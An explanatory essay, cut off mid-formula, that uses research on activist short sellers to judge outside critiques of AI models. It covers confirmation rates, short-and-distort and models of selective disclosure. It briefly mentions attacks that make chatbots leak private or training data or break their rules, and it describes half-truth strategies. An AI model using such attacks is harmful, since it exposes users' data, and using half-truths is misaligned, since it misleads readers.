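# Judging and using outside critiques of AI models: lessons from short-seller research

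## Outside critics of AI models and why short sellers are a useful comparison

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release and publish some of the results, but other people also test these systems uninvited. An outside critique is a published negative finding about an AI system by someone the developer does not employ, pay or contract. For example, a university group might show that a hiring algorithm gives older applicants lower scores, or a security firm might publish a prompt that gets a chatbot to reveal private data. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, credit outsiders' studies of algorithms with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, and the recall or redesign of products already in use.

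Many of these critics gain money, business, influence or reputation if readers believe them. Such a critic is an interested critic, and the company they criticize is the target. The prospect of gain motivates long, tedious investigations that few disinterested people would fund, but it also encourages exaggeration.

Investors have long faced the same difficulty. An activist short seller bets that a company's share price will fall, then publishes research arguing that the company is overvalued or dishonest. Economists have tracked what became of the accusations in large numbers of these campaigns, but nobody has done this on the same scale for critics of AI models.

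### Which findings count as outside critiques

A developer's own testing clearly doesn't count as outside criticism. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Microsoft's internal red team does useful work by attacking the company's own AI products to find their faults, but Microsoft pays the team's salaries.

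Work that a developer commissions is harder to classify. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the same workshop that the company recruits outside experts to attack its models, arranges specialist assessments with partners such as government AI safety institutes, and supports independent research. Examples of that research included grants for work on democratic input to AI and a collaboration with Stanford on a benchmark suite. A critique that came out of one of those grants would not be an outside critique, even if the researchers felt independent, because OpenAI funded it. The Stanford case is less clear, since a collaboration need not involve payment.

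The terms used in auditing add to the confusion. Raji and colleagues describe an audit as a comparison between how a system performs and what someone has said it should do. By convention, a first-party audit is a company's audit of its own products. A second-party audit is one by a customer or other contractual partner, as when a public agency checks for bias in software it is buying. A third-party audit is one by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. Raji and colleagues give the example of Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Facebook hired in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Because a company can hire its own third-party auditor, they separately distinguish internal oversight, by anyone with an employment or contractual tie to the target, from external oversight, by people with no such tie. Outside critiques are a form of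 external oversight, though by convention they are not audits.

The tie matters because an employer or client can stop a finding from coming out. Raji and colleagues point to Google, which dismissed members of its AI team and blocked critiques of large language models, and to reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. These anecdotes show that this can happen at large companies, on subjects of public interest, but not how often it does.

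Some borderline cases need a ruling:

- Almost every outside tester has accepted terms of service to get an account. That is a contract of sorts, but not a contract to do the testing, so the finding still counts as an outside critique. It does leave the developer with a lever, since it can close the account.
- A developer may borrow an outsider's method. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups by a methodology it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group. The claim remains Clearview's, whoever devised the test.
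- Regulators fit the letter of the definition. But they act under statute, often with power to demand documents, and the comparison with short sellers has little to offer them as critics.

### Who the critics are and what they gain

Raji and colleagues list regulators, academics, civil society groups, investigative journalists and specialised law firms among the watchdogs of algorithmic systems. Rival companies, vendors and investors do not appear there, though they are the critics with the plainest commercial motive. A fuller list, with what each stands to gain from a damaging finding, runs as follows:

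- Rival developers can win the customers who leave the target.
- Security and benchmark vendors sell the defence or the test that the finding makes people want.
- Campaign groups attract donors and members, and get a hearing from legislators.
- Academics get publications, citations and grants, and sometimes a job out of it.
- Journalists get readers and prizes.
- Litigants can win damages or a settlement, of which their lawyers often take a share.
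- Investors with a short position make money if the target's share price falls.

The categories of critic overlap. At the Stanford workshop, Nicholas Carlini described attacks that make a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that steal parts of a commercial language model. The work appeared in academic papers, but Carlini's employer was Google DeepMind, which develops competing models. Casey Ellis, founder of Bugcrowd, argued that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding flaws in ordinary software, which is a service Bugcrowd sells. That commercial interest is a reason to look for someone else who holds the view. In the same session, Lauren McIlvenny, who ran a security team at Carnegie Mellon University, also stressed the similarities, but added that flaws in AI systems are more complex.

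Not every attack by an investor qualifies either. In September 2026 Michael Burry, famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using fears about AI to build hype ahead of their stock market listings, according to IBTimes UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026). His accusation was about the companies' motives rather than an AI system, and it would be hard to confirm or refute with evidence. Neither company's shares traded on an exchange at the time, so Burry could not have shorted them directly.

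### How an activist short seller makes money

Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The short seller profits if the price drops and loses money if it rises, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates short selling in the United States. *Short Sales*, an older SEC guide, explains that the broker lends the shares from its own inventory, another client's account or another brokerage, and that the borrower must pay the lender any dividends that fall due during the loan. The borrower usually pays interest on the shares too, and the Corporate Finance Institute notes that the total grows the longer the position stays open.

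In this example, an activist fund spends some weeks reading a company's filings and interviewing former staff. It borrows 100,000 shares, sells them at $100 each, and publishes its report. Over the next month the price falls 7%, to $93. The fund then buys the shares back and returns them to the lender, which is called covering. The borrowing fee and research bill below are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the company pays no dividend.

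| | Per share | 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the borrowed shares | $100.00 | $10,000,000 |
| Cost of buying them back | −$93.00 | −$9,300,000 |
| Gain before costs | $7.00 | $700,000 |
| Borrowing fee, 3% a year for 30 days | −$0.25 | −$25,000 |
| Research and legal costs | −$1.50 | −$150,000 |
| Profit | $5.25 | $525,000 |

The research costs the same whatever the size of the bet, so a small position can lose money even when the report is correct. With these figures, the fund needs to short a little over 22,000 shares to break even. If the price rises 7% instead, the fund is down $875,000. A share price can fall only to zero but can rise without limit, so the fund's possible loss is unlimited.

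Most short sellers never publish anything; they take a position and wait for bad news. Activists publish because they want other shareholders to sell quickly, as the finance researchers Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns*. In their model, a short seller publishes only if it expects the price to fall by more than a threshold, which rises with the cost and risk of the trade. In the worked example, a fund paying a 3% borrowing fee makes money on any fall greater than 1.75%, but if the shares are scarce and the fee is 50% a year, the price has to fall by nearly 5.7% before the fund makes money. A fund that publishes despite a high fee, and with a large position, presumably thinks it has found something serious. Consistent with this, Ahn and colleagues report that heavy short selling before a fraud allegation is associated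 with worse results for the target afterwards, and that the link is stronger where shorting is costly or risky.

The figures in the table don't depend on the report being true. The fund needs the price to be $93 on the day it buys, and a convincing false report would work as well as a true one. Taking a short position, spreading misleading bad news and covering before the price recovers is the abuse known as short and distort.

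### Why compare the two

An activist short seller and an outside critic of an AI model are in much the same position. Both investigate without the target's consent, and they pay for the work themselves or find someone other than the target who will. The short seller works from filings and interviews, while the AI critic usually has only black-box access, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its outputs but can't see its internals or training data. Both benefit if their findings are damaging and people believe them.

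Short sellers and outside critics of AI models differ in the evidence available about their past performance. A short seller's report has a publication date, the exchange records the share price before and after, and later events that might support the accusation tend to be public. Ahn and colleagues could therefore take fraud campaigns from a commercial database, follow the targets' shares for a year, and check which companies later changed auditors, restated their accounts, faced class actions or were delisted. They could also look for signs of short and distort in the price and stock-lending data. They note that earlier research had found that targets' shares tend to fall after publication, which suggests that the information is credible on average, though campaigns vary widely even when the same activist runs them.

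Critics of AI models have left no such record. Carlini told the Stanford workshop that security testing of ordinary software has rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that people who found a flaw in an AI model usually wrote a paper and posted it online. A developer can also change its model after a critique without saying why, which leaves no evidence as clear as a restatement of accounts. So the short sellers' record has to serve as a stand-in. It is imperfect, because a short seller who is wrong can lose a great deal of money, and most critics of AI risk far less.

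### Which AI companies investors can short

Short sellers can bet directly only against publicly traded companies, which until recently excluded most of the companies best known for their AI models. The exceptions were large companies such as Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft and Meta, whose share prices depend on much more than AI models. Among chip makers, Nvidia and AMD have been publicly traded for years. Cerebras went public in 2026 and was, according to The Next Web, the first dedicated AI chip company to do so since the generative AI boom began.

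Two Chinese model developers listed on the Hong Kong exchange in January 2026, Zhipu on the 8th and MiniMax on the 9th, according to the industry site Awesome AI (2026). SpaceX listed in the United States on 12 June. Money's *After SpaceX's Launch, Investors Should Keep an Eye Out for These IPOs* (2026) notes that the company includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. But Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) pointed out before the listing that buyers of the stock would mainly be buying a space company. A critic who shorted SpaceX after finding a grave fault in xAI's chatbot Grok could therefore be right about the chatbot and still lose money if a successful rocket launch raised the share price.

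Anthropic is a much clearer case, since its business is its Claude models. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and had fallen about 15% to around $95 by mid-afternoon. If a critic had published a report on Claude that morning, people could easily have attributed the drop to it.

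Three days later, the fund company Leverage Shares by Themes published *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (2026), a guide to betting against the stock. Besides short selling, it covers put options, which give the holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price, and inverse funds, which the company sells and which aim to rise when the shares fall.

Investors were already betting against the sector. Short interest, the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back, rose in early November at 14 of the 16 companies covered by Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November*. Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* reported that it has since risen at Anthropic too. A lockup stops insiders from selling for a set time after a listing, and traders often expect the price to dip when it ends. A trader may short Anthropic for that reason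 without having an opinion about Claude.

OpenAI remains private. In June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing, but it had not settled on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has filed confidentially in Hong Kong and hopes to raise $3 billion (China Money Network, 2026, *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*). It is reportedly considering Shanghai as well. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is valued at around $74 billion but has no traded shares. A critic who wanted to profit from a fall in one of these companies would have to short a listed backer or supplier,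 whose share price would depend mostly on other things.

A critic can now find a fault in a model from Anthropic, Zhipu or MiniMax, short the developer's shares and publish the finding. Such a report creates three tasks, as critiques from rivals, vendors and campaigners already do, and the short sellers' record can help with them. A hospital or bank that uses the model has to judge the critique. A regulator, journal or conference has to write a disclosure rule so that readers know what the critic stands to gain. A developer or public body that wants to hear about faults early has to design a channel for reporting them.

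## How often short sellers' allegations are confirmed

Later events confirm roughly a third of the allegations that activist short sellers publish. Two separate studies found rates of 34% and about 30%. The rate is higher for allegations that existing evidence could settle. It drops to about 4% if only an SEC accounting case over the alleged faults counts as confirmation. These rates don't measure the share of allegations that are true, which nobody knows.

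### Hedge funds' allegations

*Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2019) covers 323 campaigns that 53 hedge funds ran under their own names between 1996 and 2019. The campaigns came from Activist Insight, a commercial database, and from news searches on more than 1,200 funds. Five investors, including Kynikos Associates and Whitney Tilson, ran 193 of the campaigns, so the results strongly reflect the habits of a few investors.

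In about 27% of the campaigns, short sellers alleged only that the shares were overpriced. In the rest, they alleged a specific problem, most often a bad product or business model (37.5% of all campaigns) or a threat from competitors (22.5%). They alleged fraud or bad accounting in 13.5%.

To measure accuracy, Appel and Fos excluded campaigns in the database that alleged only overvaluation, then looked for later events that matched the accusation, such as a regulator's fine. They ignored the share price. By this test, 34% of the campaigns succeeded.

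Appel and Fos were fairly generous about what counted as a match. In 2013 the fund Kerrisdale Capital argued that the chip maker EZChip was vulnerable to competitors. Six months later Cisco announced a rival processor and EZChip's shares dropped 18%, which counted as confirmation. In 2016 Kerrisdale said that Adeptus Health had saturated its markets and had unhappy customers. Adeptus fired its chief executive that year and filed for bankruptcy the next. Appel and Fos also counted this as confirmation, but conceded that other causes may have contributed.

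The best predictor of success was whether the allegation was verifiable, meaning that evidence to confirm or refute it already existed when the fund made it. That evidence could be private, such as the company's internal books. An allegation that a company has invented some of its customers is verifiable, as is a claim that a certain prompt makes a chatbot reveal private data. The definition excludes predictions, such as that a company will lose customers to a rival or that an AI developer will fall behind.

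Verifiable allegations made up 23% of the database sample, and Appel and Fos describe them as about two-thirds more likely to succeed than the rest. They don't give the two rates, but it is possible to work them out approximately. If *u* is the rate for unverifiable allegations, then

0.23 × (5/3)*u* + 0.77*u* = 0.34

which makes *u* about 29% and the rate for verifiable allegations about 49%. Their regression puts the gap at 23.6 percentage points, which would make it 52% against 29%. (The "two-thirds" seems to be that gap divided by the overall rate of 34%.) Either way, a verifiable allegation had about an even chance of confirmation.

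The size of the advantage is uncertain. The regression covers 171 campaigns, of which only about 40 can have been verifiable, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 7 to 40 points. Verifiability accounts for only about 5% of the variation in which campaigns succeeded.

### Whether the share price shows who is right

The share price reaction on the day a campaign is announced is only a weak guide to whether its allegations are good. Appel and Fos found that abnormal returns (the part of a share's price change that general market movements do not explain) averaged −7% from 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after it. But verifiable allegations did not clearly produce larger falls than unverifiable ones.

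Campaigns that later succeeded had an average abnormal return of −10.8% over those weeks, compared with −6.9% for the rest. After 200 trading days the gap had widened to about 25 percentage points. By then some of the confirming events had happened, so prices partly reflected that news rather than investors' predictions.

Publicity moved prices, but the publicized campaigns showed no sign of being more accurate. Abnormal returns were about 7 percentage points lower when a prominent outlet such as *The Wall Street Journal* covered the campaign. Later events confirmed the allegations in those campaigns slightly less often than in the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

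*Textual Analysis of Short-seller Research Reports* (Han and Lopez-Lira, 2021) also found that investors reacted slowly. Targets had an abnormal return of −4.9% on the day of publication and a further −18% over the next 12 months. Han and Lopez-Lira used language models to score how much each report focused on fraud. Reports that focused more on fraud preceded larger long-term losses, while claims of overvaluation had no predictive power.

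Appel and Fos, by contrast, found no strong link between the type of accusation and how likely it was to be confirmed. The two results are compatible. Fraud damages a share price more than a weak product does, so fraud reports could precede larger losses even if they were right no more often. Appel and Fos also had only 44 fraud or accounting campaigns in their sample, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

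The accounting researcher Antonis Kartapanis studied only fraud allegations, mostly from Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish articles about companies. According to Appel and Fos, he found that about 30% were eventually confirmed. That is close to their own figure of 34%, although the accusations and many of the accusers were different. The study dates from 2019, and Kartapanis (2025) still lists it in his CV as a working paper, so it carries less weight than peer-reviewed research.

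### What happened to the accused companies

Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, relied less on judgement about what counts as confirmation. They followed 351 reports that 25 short sellers published on US-listed companies between 1996 and 2018, and recorded events such as SEC enforcement and removal from the stock exchange.

About 87% of the reports alleged a business problem, 65% an accounting problem and 54% fraud. New evidence appeared in 55%. This was either material from outside the company's SEC filings, such as photographs or a private investigator's findings, or an unusually original analysis of the filings.

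The average report raised almost six issues. The most common kind of report, with 84 examples, made every type of allegation on the researchers' list and offered new evidence. Brendel and Ryans suggest that some of these short sellers had found a company with problems of every kind. Others may have wanted protection against a defamation suit, since a defence might need only some of the claims to be true. Long lists also make a critic's record look better, because a report with six allegations has six chances for a later event to seem to match.

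The SEC brought accounting enforcement actions against 6% of the targets, always after the short seller's report. Similar companies that no short seller in the sample had accused faced almost none. Brendel and Ryans read each of the SEC's notices and found that 64% dealt with issues raised in the report. Multiplying 6% by 64% gives the 4% mentioned at the start. Brendel and Ryans can't tell whether the reports prompted the SEC to act, since the SEC and the short sellers might have noticed the same warning signs.

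Only 31% of the targets replied within two weeks. Most of those that replied issued a denial, and some responded in more than one way, so the groups in this table overlap.

| Target's response | Share of reports | Later SEC action | Later lost listing | Abnormal return, first three days | Abnormal return, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 7% | 24% | 0% | −31% |
| Denial | 28% | 3% | 26% | −14% | −37% |
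| Further information | 12% | 2% | 30% | −13% | −32% |
| Lawsuit, filed or threatened | 6% | 0% | 50% | −16% | −46% |
| Internal investigation | 4% | 29% | 50% | −24% | −35% |
| All reports | 100% | 6% | 25% | −4% | −34% |

Companies that ignored the report about them lost their listings about as often as those that denied it, so a company's silence is very weak evidence of whether the report was right. The table also gives reason to doubt Brendel and Ryans's conclusion that the first market reaction is an effective indicator of a report's merit. On average, shares in the silent companies did not fall at first, but over the year they did nearly as badly as shares in the companies that replied.

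An internal investigation was a much worse sign. Only 14 companies opened one. Three announced that it had cleared them, six announced that it had found wrongdoing, and the other five never published the results and lost their listings. After allowing for differences between companies, Brendel and Ryans found that targets that opened an investigation were 16 to 22 percentage points more likely to leave the exchange. Investigations are expensive, and directors tend to order one when an accusation looks serious enough to create a legal duty to investigate, so the investigations probably didn't cause the delistings.

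There are only fourteen cases, and all of them concern corporate misconduct. Still, if an AI developer hires an outside law firm to investigate a critique, that may be better evidence of a real problem than any statement from its press office.

### Whether anonymous critics are less reliable

Readers can look up how often a named critic has been right before, but some measures of that record predict later results better than others. Hu and Walther (2020), in *Persistence of Activist Short-Sellers' Performance*, found that large price falls after a short seller's earlier reports did not predict large falls after later ones. But short sellers who had picked companies that were later delisted tended to do so again.

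An author with a new pen name has no record, and economists' theory of reputation predicts that such authors will lie more. Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, tested this on negative Seeking Alpha articles about mid-sized and large companies. He compared 1,720 pseudonymous articles from 2010 to 2017 with articles about similar companies by authors using their real names. After the pseudonymous articles, share prices tended to fall and then rebound within days. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at $20.1 billion.

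He also found suspicious trading in options. Purchases of put options, which pay off when a share falls, rose just before the pseudonymous articles appeared. Two to five days later, trading shifted towards call options, which pay off when a share rises. Someone seemed to know that an article was coming and that its effect would fade. Mitts acknowledges that he can't prove the authors made the trades, but few other people could have known about the articles in advance.

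His main example is an article about Insulet, a maker of insulin pumps, published on 29 November 2016 by an author called SkyTides. It accused the chief executive of telling staff to bribe doctors. Insulet's shares fell almost 7%, from $35.21 the day before publication to $32.77 on 1 December, and were back at about $35 by 5 December.

Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, published a furious reply. Block (2022), in *Distorting the Shorts*, made several objections that anyone can check against the data Mitts had posted online:

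- Only 359 of the 1,720 articles came from authors who disclosed a short position. Those articles show no rebound.
- A further 402 articles appeared within ten days of the company's earnings announcement, when share prices and options trading are volatile anyway. The V comes almost entirely from these.
- After the remaining 959 articles, prices barely moved (−0.27%).
- The V appears only if the sample leaves out companies worth less than about $2 billion. Most activist short selling is aimed at companies smaller than that.

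Mitts told *The New York Times* that some authors might be lying about their positions. That is a reasonable answer to the first objection, since a manipulator has good reason to hide a short position, but it does not answer the objection about earnings announcements, which is the most damaging of the four. The objection about the size limit is harder to judge. Mitts had explained that small companies' prices adjust too slowly for a rebound to show up reliably. Block found that the V generally gets sharper as the limit rises, which both men can explain with their own theories.

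Block is half right about Insulet. He points out that shares in comparable companies fell and recovered on the same days. By the prices he gives, ten of those companies fell 5.2% on average while Insulet fell 6.9%, so most of the drop was common to the industry. But the ten regained only 2.4% by 5 December, while Insulet regained 7.2%. Block also reports that SkyTides made just $1,369.91 from 14 put contracts, bought before an earlier article on the company. His evidence is a tax form that SkyTides supplied, but the SkyTides statement he quotes mentions two contracts, not 14.

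Both men had money at stake. Mitts set up a consulting firm in August 2018, about two months after first posting the study, and has worked for companies that short sellers attacked, including Burford Capital, a target of Muddy Waters. An English judge called part of his analysis for Burford "fundamentally flawed". The 2020 version of the study says that Mitts consults on such matters but doesn't name clients. Block makes a living from short selling and wrote while American authorities were investigating the industry. He accuses Mitts of possible fraud, but nothing he presents shows it. His count of the 359 articles is still valid because it depends on Mitts's data rather than Block's word.

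Brendel and Ryans found less cause for concern. Of the 351 reports they studied, 56 had anonymous authors, and these did not differ detectably from the rest in how the targets replied or in what happened later. This doesn't refute Mitts, because their sample included only short sellers who had published more than one report and disclosed their positions. It left out anyone who invents a pen name, uses it once and drops it, which is the behaviour that most worries Mitts.

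For critics who sign their work, the evidence is fairly reassuring. Appel and Fos found no rebound after hedge funds' campaigns, and abnormal returns had reached about −10% after 100 trading days. Ahn and colleagues' summary of *Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (2024) for CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that a third of the campaigns showed a V, a price drop followed by a rebound, within five days. But those targets did no better in the long run than the others, and there was no systematic evidence that the short sellers closed their positions quickly. The paper concludes that publishing under your own name discourages short and distort. It doesn't always prevent it, as Andrew Left, the public face of Citron Research, was criminally convicted in June 2026.

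A rebound in the share price is poor evidence that an accusation was false. In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud, and the shares fell 11% that day. The company published a rebuttal and the price recovered. According to Block, a rule-making petition that Mitts signed in 2020 cited the episode as an example of abuse. Brendel and Ryans report that the SEC later found violations related to issues Markopolos had raised, and that General Electric agreed in December 2020 to pay $200 million.

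### Why a confirmation rate is not a truth rate

An accusation can be true and never be confirmed. Brendel and Ryans found no company in their sample that simply admitted the accusations were correct. The closest case they know of is Gowex, a Spanish company outside the sample, whose chief executive confessed after a report by Gotham City Research. Lawyers' confidentiality usually protects internal investigations, so the company can keep the findings secret. The SEC weighs the cost of a case before opening one. Another company may also buy the target, as happened after 18% of the reports, and then there may be nobody left with a reason to check the accusation.

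Confirmation can also take years. Appel and Fos found more bankruptcies among targets than among similar companies, but the difference did not appear until the third year after the campaign. Counting too early will therefore misclassify some correct accusations as failures.

Herbalife is an example of the opposite error. In 2012 Bill Ackman of the hedge fund Pershing Square called the nutrition company a "criminal enterprise" and a "pyramid scheme". In 2016 Herbalife settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. According to *Negative Activism* (Bliss, Molk and Partnoy, 2020), the company agreed to pay $200 million, accept an outside monitor and change some of its business practices. But the FTC did not call it a pyramid scheme. Appel and Fos recorded the campaign as a success and admitted that the decision was partly subjective. A stricter reader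 could fairly have recorded it as a failure or a partial failure.

A critic with enough money can help bring about the event that later counts as confirmation. In this case, Pershing Square had a $1 billion short position in the company and organised a campaign against it, and Bliss and colleagues note that members of Congress and others pressed the FTC to act. Short sellers can also help bring about lawsuits, since shareholders' lawyers often base their claims on short sellers' research.

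A formula shows how much these errors matter. Let *t* be the share of accusations that are true, *d* the chance that a true one receives confirmation, and *f* the chance that a false one does, through coincidence or generous coding. The confirmation rate *c* is then

*c* = *dt* + *f*(1 − *t*), so that *t* = (*c* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In Appel and Fos, 34% of accusations were confirmed. If half of true accusations and a tenth of false ones are confirmed, then 60% of all accusations are true. If the chances are 80% and 20% instead, only 23% are true. Nobody has measured these chances, and both pairs seem possible, so the share of accusations that are true could easily be above or below half.

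The confirmation rate also depends on which companies get accused. Short sellers look for trouble and publish only when they expect to profit from a report. In both large samples, the targets were growing fast or highly valued, and other investors were already betting against them unusually heavily. Brendel and Ryans also found that targets more often showed statistical signs of manipulated earnings. The confirmation rate would be much lower for accusations made at random, and it may not carry over to critics who choose their targets in other ways, for example because the target is a competitor.

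### How a 30% rate can still be informative

Whether a 30% confirmation rate is poor depends on the base rate, which is how often the same problem comes to light at companies that nobody accused.

Suppose that out of 1,000 broadly similar companies, 30 (a base rate of 3%) have a serious accounting problem that becomes public within a few years. Short sellers accuse 50 of the 1,000, and 15 of the accusations are confirmed.

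| | Problem comes to light | No problem comes to light | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accused | 15 | 35 | 50 | 30% |
| Not accused | 15 | 935 | 950 | 1.6% |
| All companies | 30 | 970 | 1,000 | 3% |

In this invented example, an accused company is 19 times as likely as an unaccused one to have a problem that comes to light. For someone who knew only the base rate, an accusation should raise the estimated probability of such a problem from 3% to 30%. Short sellers accused half of the companies with a problem (15 of 30) but only 3.6% of the rest (35 of 970). The ratio of these two shares, about 14, is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. Very few warning signs visible to outsiders are as strong.

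The same 30% means much less if the problem is common:

| Base rate | Rate after an accusation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 42 |
| 3% | 30% | 14 |
| 10% | 30% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 30% | 1.7 |
| 30% | 30% | 1 (the accusation adds nothing) |

Real base rates are available for only a few outcomes. Brendel and Ryans found SEC accounting cases at 6% of targeted companies and almost none of the similar companies, so being targeted seems to be strong evidence of such a case, even though few targets face one. Being targeted is weaker evidence that a chief executive will be sacked. Appel and Fos found that short campaigns were associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the yearly rate of sackings, which averaged 2.6% among matched companies. That suggests the risk rose to between two and three times its usual level.

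Appel and Fos did not apply the same coding to companies that nobody had accused, so there is no base rate to compare with their headline figure of 34%. The base rate could be quite high. Many technology companies will see a large competitor launch a rival product within a few years, as EZChip did, whether or not a hedge fund predicts it. Generous coding raises both the confirmation rate and the base rate, so a critic with an impressive record of vague predictions may have shown very little.

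Someone weighing a critique of an AI model should therefore ask how many rival models have the same fault. If the right prompt can make almost any chatbot break its rules, a security vendor's report that a particular chatbot does so will nearly always be correct, but it will give a hospital no reason to choose a different one.

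## What a critic gains from accuracy and from exaggeration

Readers can't look up a confirmation rate for most critics of AI models. But a hospital weighing a security vendor's report can still ask what the vendor would gain by exaggerating and what it would lose if caught. Economists have studied these incentives since the early 1980s, using simple mathematical models in which one party knows something, another has to act on it, and the two want different things. Their answers depend mainly on whether the second party can check what the first party says.

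### When nobody can check the claim

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models talk that is free for the speaker and that the listener can't verify, now usually called cheap talk. The listener knows how far the speaker's wishes differ from its own and allows for the difference. As a result, the speaker stays vague, revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The message is more informative when the two parties want similar things.

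Suppose a fault in a chatbot is equally likely to have any severity from 0 to 100. The hospital wants an accurate estimate, while the critic wants the hospital to think the fault is 10 points worse than it is. Exact scores can't work, because the critic would add 10 points, the hospital would subtract 10, the critic would then add 20, and so on. But two vague words can work, if "minor" means anything below 30 and "serious" means anything above. The hospital then estimates 15, the middle of the range, when it hears "minor" and 65 when it hears "serious". A critic who has found a fault of exactly 30 wants the hospital to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so the critic has no preference between the two words. The critic prefers "minor" for a milder fault and "serious" for a worse one, and therefore uses both words honestly.

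If the critic wants to exaggerate by only 5 points, the hospital can still learn something from a report that uses three grades of severity. If the critic wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the hospital learns nothing, however many grades the report uses.

A short seller who is about to cover wants readers to think the worst whatever the truth is, which puts it well past that limit. On these assumptions, investors should ignore its reports. In practice, share prices fall after the reports come out, and later events confirm about a third of the allegations. The model leaves out that readers can check some claims and that critics can suffer for making false ones.

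### When readers can check what the critic publishes

Other economists start from the opposite assumption, that people can withhold information but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls models with this assumption games of persuasion or verifiable disclosure.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, used this assumption to examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out the truth. They found that a sufficiently shrewd reader may not need the competition. Suppose a vendor tries ten kinds of attack on a chatbot and publishes the three that worked. A reader who knows that the vendor tried ten and sells a defence can infer that the other seven failed, because the vendor would have published any that worked.

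To draw that inference, a reader must understand the subject, know which conclusion would benefit the critic, and think through what the critic would have done. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough for readers who can't do this. It helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then has a reason to publish what the other leaves out.

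Two rival AI developers are opposed in this way only where their models differ. If the same attack works on both models, neither developer wins customers by announcing it. A buyer who reads only what rivals publish about each other will learn a lot about the faults that distinguish their models but very little about those the models share.

The hardest condition to meet is that the reader knows what evidence the critic has. A reader often can't tell whether the vendor tried ten attacks or three. *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (Gao and Lu, 2024) models this uncertainty. In the model, an investor finds a piece of evidence about a company and may also find context that helps to interpret it. The investor trades, decides how much to publish, and then closes the position. The model assumes that everything the investor publishes is true.

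Gao and Lu's example is a fictional coffee chain whose customers have started buying fewer items per order. Regular customers may be losing interest, or the chain may be attracting new customers who place small orders. They show that the investor always publishes the receipts, because the investor earns nothing by staying silent, but publishes the context only if it is dramatic enough to move the price a long way.

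Here is how that misleads people, in invented numbers. The shares cost $100. The receipts alone would push the price down to $60, but the context shows that the company is really worth $108. An investor who publishes everything can buy first and make $8 a share. One who shorts the shares and publishes only the receipts makes $40 if nobody else supplies the context, and loses $8 if somebody does. With an even chance of that, the short seller expects to make $16, twice the honest profit. The honest report becomes the better choice once the chance that the context comes out exceeds two-thirds. (Gao and Lu's investors also suspect omissions and discount the bare report accordingly, which these figures ignore.)

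A bare report of this kind is a half-truth, literally true but misleading because of what it leaves out. A carefully worded SkyTides article about Insulet, for example, claimed to have evidence that the company had paid off a whistleblower. Mitts points out that the evidence was that a court had agreed to seal parts of a former employee's complaint, and the author guessed from this that there had been a settlement. The article also reported "allegations" of bribery, which somebody could have made even if no bribe was ever paid.

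Two of Gao and Lu's other results are counterintuitive. First, a more competent investor withholds context less often, yet the market reacts less when that investor publishes a report without context, because traders suspect that a competent investor would have found it. Second, a target that is better able to reply doesn't necessarily face fewer half-truths. The risk of a rebuttal deters some critics, but if readers expect a reply and none comes, they take the silence as confirmation, so an unanswered half-truth does more damage and earns the critic more. An AI developer that sets up a team to answer critics may therefore not face fewer half-truths.

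### Why a critic with a good name sometimes distorts

A critic who expects to publish again has a reputation to protect, which ought to keep its reports accurate. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, showed why reputation works only partly. Even an honest critic is sometimes wrong because its information is noisy, so readers can't be sure whether a wrong report was a mistake or a lie. An opportunist can therefore keep distorting its reports without readers ever fully finding out.

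Mitts sets out the arithmetic. Good and bad news about a company are equally likely. Let *p* be the chance that the critic's private information is right and ρ the readers' belief that the critic is honest. An opportunist passes on its information faithfully with probability *q* and reverses it otherwise. The chance π that a report is right is then

π = ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

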